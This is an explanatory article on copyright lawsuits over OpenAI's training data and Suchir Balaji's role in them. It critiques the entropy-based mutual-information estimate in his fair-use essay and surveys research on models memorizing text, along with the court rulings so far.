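Lawsuits have produced many more claims about the data, but most are still allegations. In June 2026 The New York Times filed a proposed *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The complaint's best-documented figure comes from OpenAI, whose published list of the top websites in WebText, the dataset behind GPT-2, ranks nytimes.com fifth with 333,160 entries. For GPT-3, the complaint relies on OpenWebText2, an outside reconstruction of WebText2, where Times pages make up 1.23%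 of the sources. WebText2 supplied 22% of the text GPT-3 trained on, so if the reconstruction is accurate and those pages were of average length, they supplied about 0.27%. That is a small share overall but a large one for a single publisher, and Times pages in Common Crawl would add to it.

According to the complaint, Common Crawl contains at least 16 million unique records of Times content. But OpenAI's filters discarded most of Common Crawl for GPT-3, and nobody outside the company can say how many Times articles remained, though journalism probably scored better on those filters than most pages. The complaint also gives 45 terabytes as the size of the training set for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That matches the amount of Common Crawl text OpenAI collected for GPT-3 before filtering, so it is not a sound estimate of how much text any of these models was trained on. The figure of 13 trillion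 tokens for GPT-4 comes from a reported leak.

GPT-4's ability to reproduce particular articles is better evidence that it trained on them. The complaint presents scores of examples in which GPT-4 allegedly reproduced long passages of Times articles nearly word for word. A model without web access could hardly do this unless the passages were in its training data, although it may have learned them from copies on other sites.

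In the *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed that September, book authors separately allege that OpenAI downloaded millions of books without paying and obtained some of them by file-sharing from LibGen, a pirate library. A judge's *Opinion and Order* (2025), from that December, also describes OpenAI's datasets as containing articles, books and scraped web pages. But the description cites the plaintiffs' complaint throughout, so it repeats their allegations and is not a finding.

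OpenAI and news publishers also dispute what the company can find in its own data. In July 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported that the publishers had asked for sanctions against OpenAI, with their lawyers accusing it of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data for their articles. They rely on a deposition whose public version is largely redacted. According to PPC Land, the publishers now say OpenAI took 10.8 million articles, and redactions cover much of what each side considers its strongest material. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. These requests were still pending on November 11, 2026, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

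### GPT-4o and o1

Balaji's later credits are for different work. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a model that handles text, images and sound, lists him as a core contributor under "Language". The same list has about 200 names, so the credit reveals little about what he did. Four other people led the pretraining data work. The card gives somewhat more detail about data sources than the GPT-4 report did. It lists web crawls, standard machine learning datasets and partnerships that gave OpenAI access to paywalled content and archives, but it gives no amounts or shares.

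His credit on o1 is more specific. OpenAI released the first version of this model in September 2024, a month after Balaji left. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem in a long passage of text before answering. This kind of research involves collecting problems with checkable answers, building software to grade the model's attempts, and finding out which training methods improve its reasoning. OpenAI lists Balaji among 47 core contributors to reasoning research, with separate groups for 21 "foundational contributors" and seven leaders, and a longer list of ordinary contributors after them. He was therefore more than a marginal participant, but the names are again alphabetical and listed without roles, so his part in o1 is less clear than his part in WebGPT.

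OpenAI gave the title "core contributor" mostly to people with a named responsibility on GPT-4, but to a large part of the technical staff on GPT-4o. The fact that Balaji had the title on the later models but not on GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that he became more senior.

### How the data work changed his mind

Balaji described his data work to The New York Times for a profile published in October 2024. According to the version carried by The Japan Times, he helped gather and organize the enormous amounts of internet data that OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. He assumed at the time that the company was free to use any of it, copyrighted or not, and did not think carefully about the law. He reconsidered after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and concluded that OpenAI's use of copyrighted data was illegal and that products like ChatGPT were damaging the internet.

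Balaji explained his earlier view by saying he had thought of GPT-4 as research. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he told the Times, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company’s Data Scraping Practices* (2024). OpenAI replied that it used publicly available data in ways that fair use protects. Balaji argued against that position in an essay on his website.

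According to Schulman, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release. If both accounts are right, Balaji did most of his work on GPT-4's pretraining data before he had serious doubts about it. The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment* (2024), which also draws on the Times, dates the start of his disillusionment to 2022 and links it to the work itself.

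In O'Brien's account for the Associated Press, Balaji's views seem to have changed more slowly. O'Brien also writes that organizing the datasets eventually led Balaji to question the technology, but especially after newspapers, novelists and others began to sue. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the Times sued that December. Balaji stayed until August 2024 and is credited on GPT-4o and o1.

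Balaji also had concerns about OpenAI beyond copyright. He told the Associated Press that he grew more disillusioned after the board fired and rehired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that he worried about hallucinations in the company's products. He said he concentrated on copyright because it was the issue that was "actually possible to do something about." According to Schulman, Balaji doubted that AI would surpass humans as soon as the rest of the company seemed to believe, and was interested in a doctorate and in less conventional ideas about how to build intelligence.

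Lawyers for the Times named Balaji in a court filing on November 18, 2024, as someone who might have "unique and relevant documents" on whether OpenAI had willfully infringed copyright. He died that month without giving a deposition, so his public account of the data work comes from interviews.

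## October 2024: Balaji's estimate of how much training data reaches ChatGPT's output

Balaji's essay, dated October 23, 2024, concerns fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts judge fair use by weighing four factors together, and Balaji thought none of them seemed to favor OpenAI. On the purpose of the use, he argued that ChatGPT is a commercial product whose answers can replace the pages it learned from, such as a programmer's explanation on the question site Stack Overflow. On the nature of the copied work, he noted that the law protects creative writing more than factual writing, but he expected this factor to matter least and to give OpenAI no strong support. On the amount used, he concluded that even the reading most generous to OpenAI would not clearly favor it. On the market for the original, he cited a study that found a 12% fall in Stack Overflow's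 traffic after ChatGPT's release. He also argued that training without a license deprives owners of fees like those OpenAI was already paying some publishers.

### Measuring creative choices in bits

The amount of a work that ChatGPT uses can be measured in its training data or in its output. Training copies whole works, but ChatGPT's answers almost never do, so the amount in the output looks close to zero. Balaji rejected counting only copied text, because anyone could then escape copyright by changing a few words. He argued that copyright protects an author's creative choices, and a novel is a long series of choices between words. He used entropy, which measures choices, to estimate how much of the authors' creative choice passes into the output.

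Let X be the training data and Y the model's output. The information they share, called mutual information, is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y|X) is the entropy of the output when the training data is known. Anyone who can see a trained model's token probabilities can estimate it. H(Y) is the entropy when the training data is unknown. To measure it, a researcher would have to train a separate model on every dataset OpenAI might have collected, then pool the outputs.

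Suppose there are only two possible datasets, equally likely. If a model trained on one always writes "heads" and a model trained on the other always writes "tails", H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|X) is zero, and the output shares 1 bit with the training data. If both models always write "heads", H(Y) and H(Y|X) are both zero, and the output shares no information with the training data because it would be the same with either dataset.

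Balaji then divided by the information in the training data to get the relative mutual information, or RMI:

RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X).

Nobody can retrain ChatGPT on every possible dataset, so Balaji needed a way around H(Y). He assumed that it is at least as large as H(X). His reasoning was that a model that fits its data perfectly writes text as varied as the data, and so does a model that memorizes its data, while a model that fits poorly adds noise. With that assumption, putting H(X) in place of H(Y) can only make the result smaller:

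RMI = [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(X) ≥ [H(X) − H(Y|X)] / H(X) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X).

The last expression depends only on the entropy of the model's output and the entropy of ordinary text. But if H(Y) is smaller than H(X), the substitution makes the result larger, and the formula is no longer a lower bound.

### Shakespeare and ChatGPT

For the first demonstration, Balaji fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on some of Shakespeare's works and prompted it with "First Citizen:". After one pass through the text, the model wrote new but incoherent lines with high entropy. After five passes, its output mixed memorized and new passages. After ten, it reproduced the opening of *Coriolanus*, which begins with those words. He applied the formula to the five-pass model, using 0.95 bits per character for H(X), the midpoint of Shannon's range for English.

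This small experiment is well designed because the prompt stays the same while the amount of training changes, so a reader can see the output move toward the training text. It also shows why repetition matters, which is relevant to GPT-3 because OpenAI trained it on some sources about three times. But fine-tuning a small model on one author's writing differs greatly from training a large model on much of the web.

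The second demonstration used a few ChatGPT answers, including some jokes. From their entropy per token, Balaji estimated that 73% to 94% of the output corresponded to information in the training data. With H(X) at 0.95, those figures imply an output entropy of about 0.26 to 0.06 bits per character. The lower estimate is more sensitive to the choice of H(X). The same answers would give 57% to 90% at 0.6 bits, the bottom of Shannon's range, and 80% to 96% at 1.3 bits, the top.

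A handful of answers can't represent everything people ask ChatGPT. Balaji also had no comparison like the one in the Shakespeare test, because he couldn't see how a model trained on other data would answer the same prompts.

The percentages also don't measure the share of a copyrighted work that someone used, which is the subject of the third factor. GPT-3's filtered web text alone was 570 gigabytes, or roughly 540 billion bits of information at 0.95 bits per character. A 1,000-character answer can hold at most about 4,750 bits if it uses only letters and spaces, so its RMI under the literal definition is less than a hundred-millionth. Balaji's figures make sense only as a comparison between equal lengths of output and ordinary text. They cannot show whether an answer drew on half of one article or a few bits from each of a million.

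### Why RLHF lowers entropy

Balaji named RLHF as the main reason for ChatGPT's low entropy. He wrote that one of RLHF's main aims is to reduce hallucinations, which randomness in sampling often causes. A model with zero entropy could easily avoid hallucinating, but it would act like a database that retrieves its training text.

Balaji had already met this drop in entropy in his work on WebGPT. The essay doesn't mention that work and relies on public information, so any link between the two is an inference, though a reasonable one. Reinforcement learning can also lower entropy without any effort to reduce hallucinations. With a KL penalty of size β, the policy that earns the highest total reward gives each answer a probability

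new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β).

WebGPT used a β of 0.02. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.05 points higher, that answer becomes about 12 times as probable as the other at the optimum, and the entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to about 0.39. Real training runs move toward this optimum but stop short of it. The entropy falls because the reward model scores one answer higher, which doesn't mean that answer copies more from anyone's text than the other does.

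Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute some of the lost variety to labelers, who tend to prefer familiar text. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models from different companies also give similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

That second result bears directly on Balaji's assumption, because if models trained on different data give the same few answers, H(Y) is low for those prompts, perhaps well below H(X). The comparison is imperfect, since the companies' web data overlaps and some developers train on other models' output, but it is closer to a measurement of H(Y) than anything in the essay.

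### Where the bound fails

A prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" has one obvious answer, "Paris", which almost any large collection of text would teach a model to give. If H(X) is 0.95 bits per character, H(Y) is 0.30 and H(Y|X) is 0.20 for such a prompt, the true RMI is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.95, or about 11%. Balaji's formula gives 1 − 0.20 / 0.95, or about 79%.

The error comes from ignoring the prompt's effect on entropy. H(X) is the entropy of English text in general, but the question has already narrowed down what the answer can say. A short factual answer would have low entropy whoever wrote it. The formula attributes the entire drop in entropy to the training data, although the question accounts for most of it.

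| Situation, with H(X) = 0.95 | H(Y) | Entropy of the trained model's output | True RMI | Balaji's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recites whatever text it trained on | 0.95 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The output varies as much as ordinary text across datasets | 0.95 | 0.20 | 79% | 79% |
| The prompt has one obvious answer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 11% | 79% |
| Every dataset leads to the same output | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

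In the last two rows, H(Y) is below H(X), and the formula gives too high an estimate. It would give 100% for a program that ignored its training data and printed the letter "a" forever. Without the assumption, low output entropy proves very little about RMI. H(Y) could be as low as H(Y|X), so the only guaranteed lower bound on RMI is zero.

Balaji wrote that his ChatGPT figures could be too high if RLHF pushed H(Y) below H(X). He called the analysis "pretty rough" and described exact measurement as an open research question. But he gave the caveat only one sentence, even though it applies to the case he was estimating. He had just argued that RLHF makes ChatGPT's output less random, and this also lowers H(Y) unless models trained on different data then produce different answers. The 73% to 94% range is therefore not a safe lower bound, and the essay contains no data to calculate a better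 one.

Balaji fell back on an empirical correlation between low entropy and the use of training data. He thought ChatGPT's jokes were obviously memorized because it produced them almost word for word each time. He may well be right about jokes, since people repeat them online in nearly the same words. But the same inference is unsafe for a question like the capital of France, where answers vary little because only one is correct.

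A researcher could run a fairer test on a small scale by fine-tuning many copies of GPT-2 on different authors, giving them all the same prompt, and pooling their outputs to estimate H(Y). If the copies' outputs differed greatly from one another and each copy was nearly deterministic, the bound would hold for that prompt.

### Memorized text in large models

Research on memorization supports part of Balaji's intuition. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes memorization as a model giving unusually high probability to particular sequences from its training data. A model's entropy should be low when it recites a passage it has memorized. But low entropy doesn't necessarily mean the model is reciting, because grammar, common facts and a narrow question can also make the next token predictable.

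Their main example is Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Given the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and a rule that always selects the most probable token, it continues with the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Researchers extracted effectively the whole book from the model. In four sample passages, most differences from the original were in formatting or American versus British spelling. The extraction gave the same result each time on the hardware they tried.

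So a large model can hold a long copyrighted work almost intact, even if its everyday answers look original. But Lemley and Cooper warn against generalizing, even across one model's training data. A model may have memorized one book and kept only loose patterns from another, which a single percentage for ChatGPT would hide. Commercial systems can also filter their output, so users may never see text the underlying model has memorized.

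Results from small models don't transfer easily either. Carlini, a computer scientist known for extracting training data from language models, advises anyone making a legal argument about a model other than GPT-2 to study that model. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models memorize more than smaller ones. Balaji's Shakespeare test could therefore underestimate the risk in ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's developers also remove duplicates from the training data and train on most of the text fewer than ten times.

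Extraction studies compare the output with a known original, which gives them a clear advantage over the entropy method. But they need that original, whereas Balaji's approach requires no access to OpenAI's data, which made it attractive to outsiders in 2024. A researcher could use low entropy to choose which answers to check against the web, but not to determine whether they were copies.

### Shared information and protected expression

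Even a correct RMI would not measure copyright infringement. US copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts, ideas or methods. Before comparing two works, a court sets aside the unprotected parts. Mutual information does not exclude them, so it counts a date, a rule of grammar and a striking image in the same unit.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, make a related objection to theoretical results on how much information a model retains. Those results show that the model retains some information, but not whether that information is expression. Their example is an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key, which holds as much information as the readable file but arguably isn't a copy in the legal sense.

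An information score can overstate or understate how much protected material an output takes. Balaji's own example was a question about why 0.1 + 0.2 gives a slightly wrong result in computer arithmetic. ChatGPT's answer shared its substance with the one on Stack Overflow, but he acknowledged that the two weren't substantially similar. A high score here would mostly reflect facts, which copyright doesn't protect. A novel is different, because copyright can cover its characters and the structure of its story. As Haviv and colleagues point out, even a thorough rewording can infringe if it takes these. Such a rewording could share few word choices with the original, so both the information score and WebGPT's ten-word filter could miss it.

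Balaji was right that copyright covers more than exact copying, and that a search for matching text would miss some of what a model copies. But his entropy-based estimate goes wrong because it treats every word choice as protected, including many that any competent writer would make when stating the same fact.

### Replies and rulings

Mark Lemley, the Stanford law professor who later wrote with Cooper, told The New York Times in 2024 that he disagreed with the claim that services like ChatGPT break copyright law. Lemley has represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including Bartz and Kadrey, though he had no clients as of July 2026. His later position leaves room for some liability. He and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. That test depends on the particular work and does not involve average entropy.

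Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Times that it was "time for Congress to step in", as quoted in Futurism's *Fair Misuse*. In 2025, he told Garfinkle and Schwartz of Fortune that the essay was like "the argument of a really smart non-lawyer" without a thorough understanding of the subject. This is a fair criticism of the step from information to protected expression, but it doesn't address the mathematics, where the problem is the assumption about H(Y).

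OpenAI had responded to Balaji by invoking fair use. According to Hendrix, it argues in court that models learn from works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers call training unlicensed copying that leads to competing products. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive filings on October 30, 2026, including one from the US government. It left out the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supports neither side. Wikimedia argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. On that view, a browsing system like WebGPT could carry more legal risk than the pretraining that troubled Balaji.

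US courts have so far considered what a use does and whether it replaces the original, and have not tried to measure shared information. In 2025, two federal judges in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) reads both decisions as applying the established rule that copying is fair use if it doesn't convey an author's original expression to a new audience, unless it causes significant market harm. The judge in Kadrey stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of such harm, so Balaji's argument about substitution could still succeed in a case with better evidence. That argument gained support in September 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a rival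 research tool. The court treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. In the OpenAI litigation, Judge Stein refused in 2025 to dismiss claims that some outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. The question of fair use was still undecided when he accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6, 2026.
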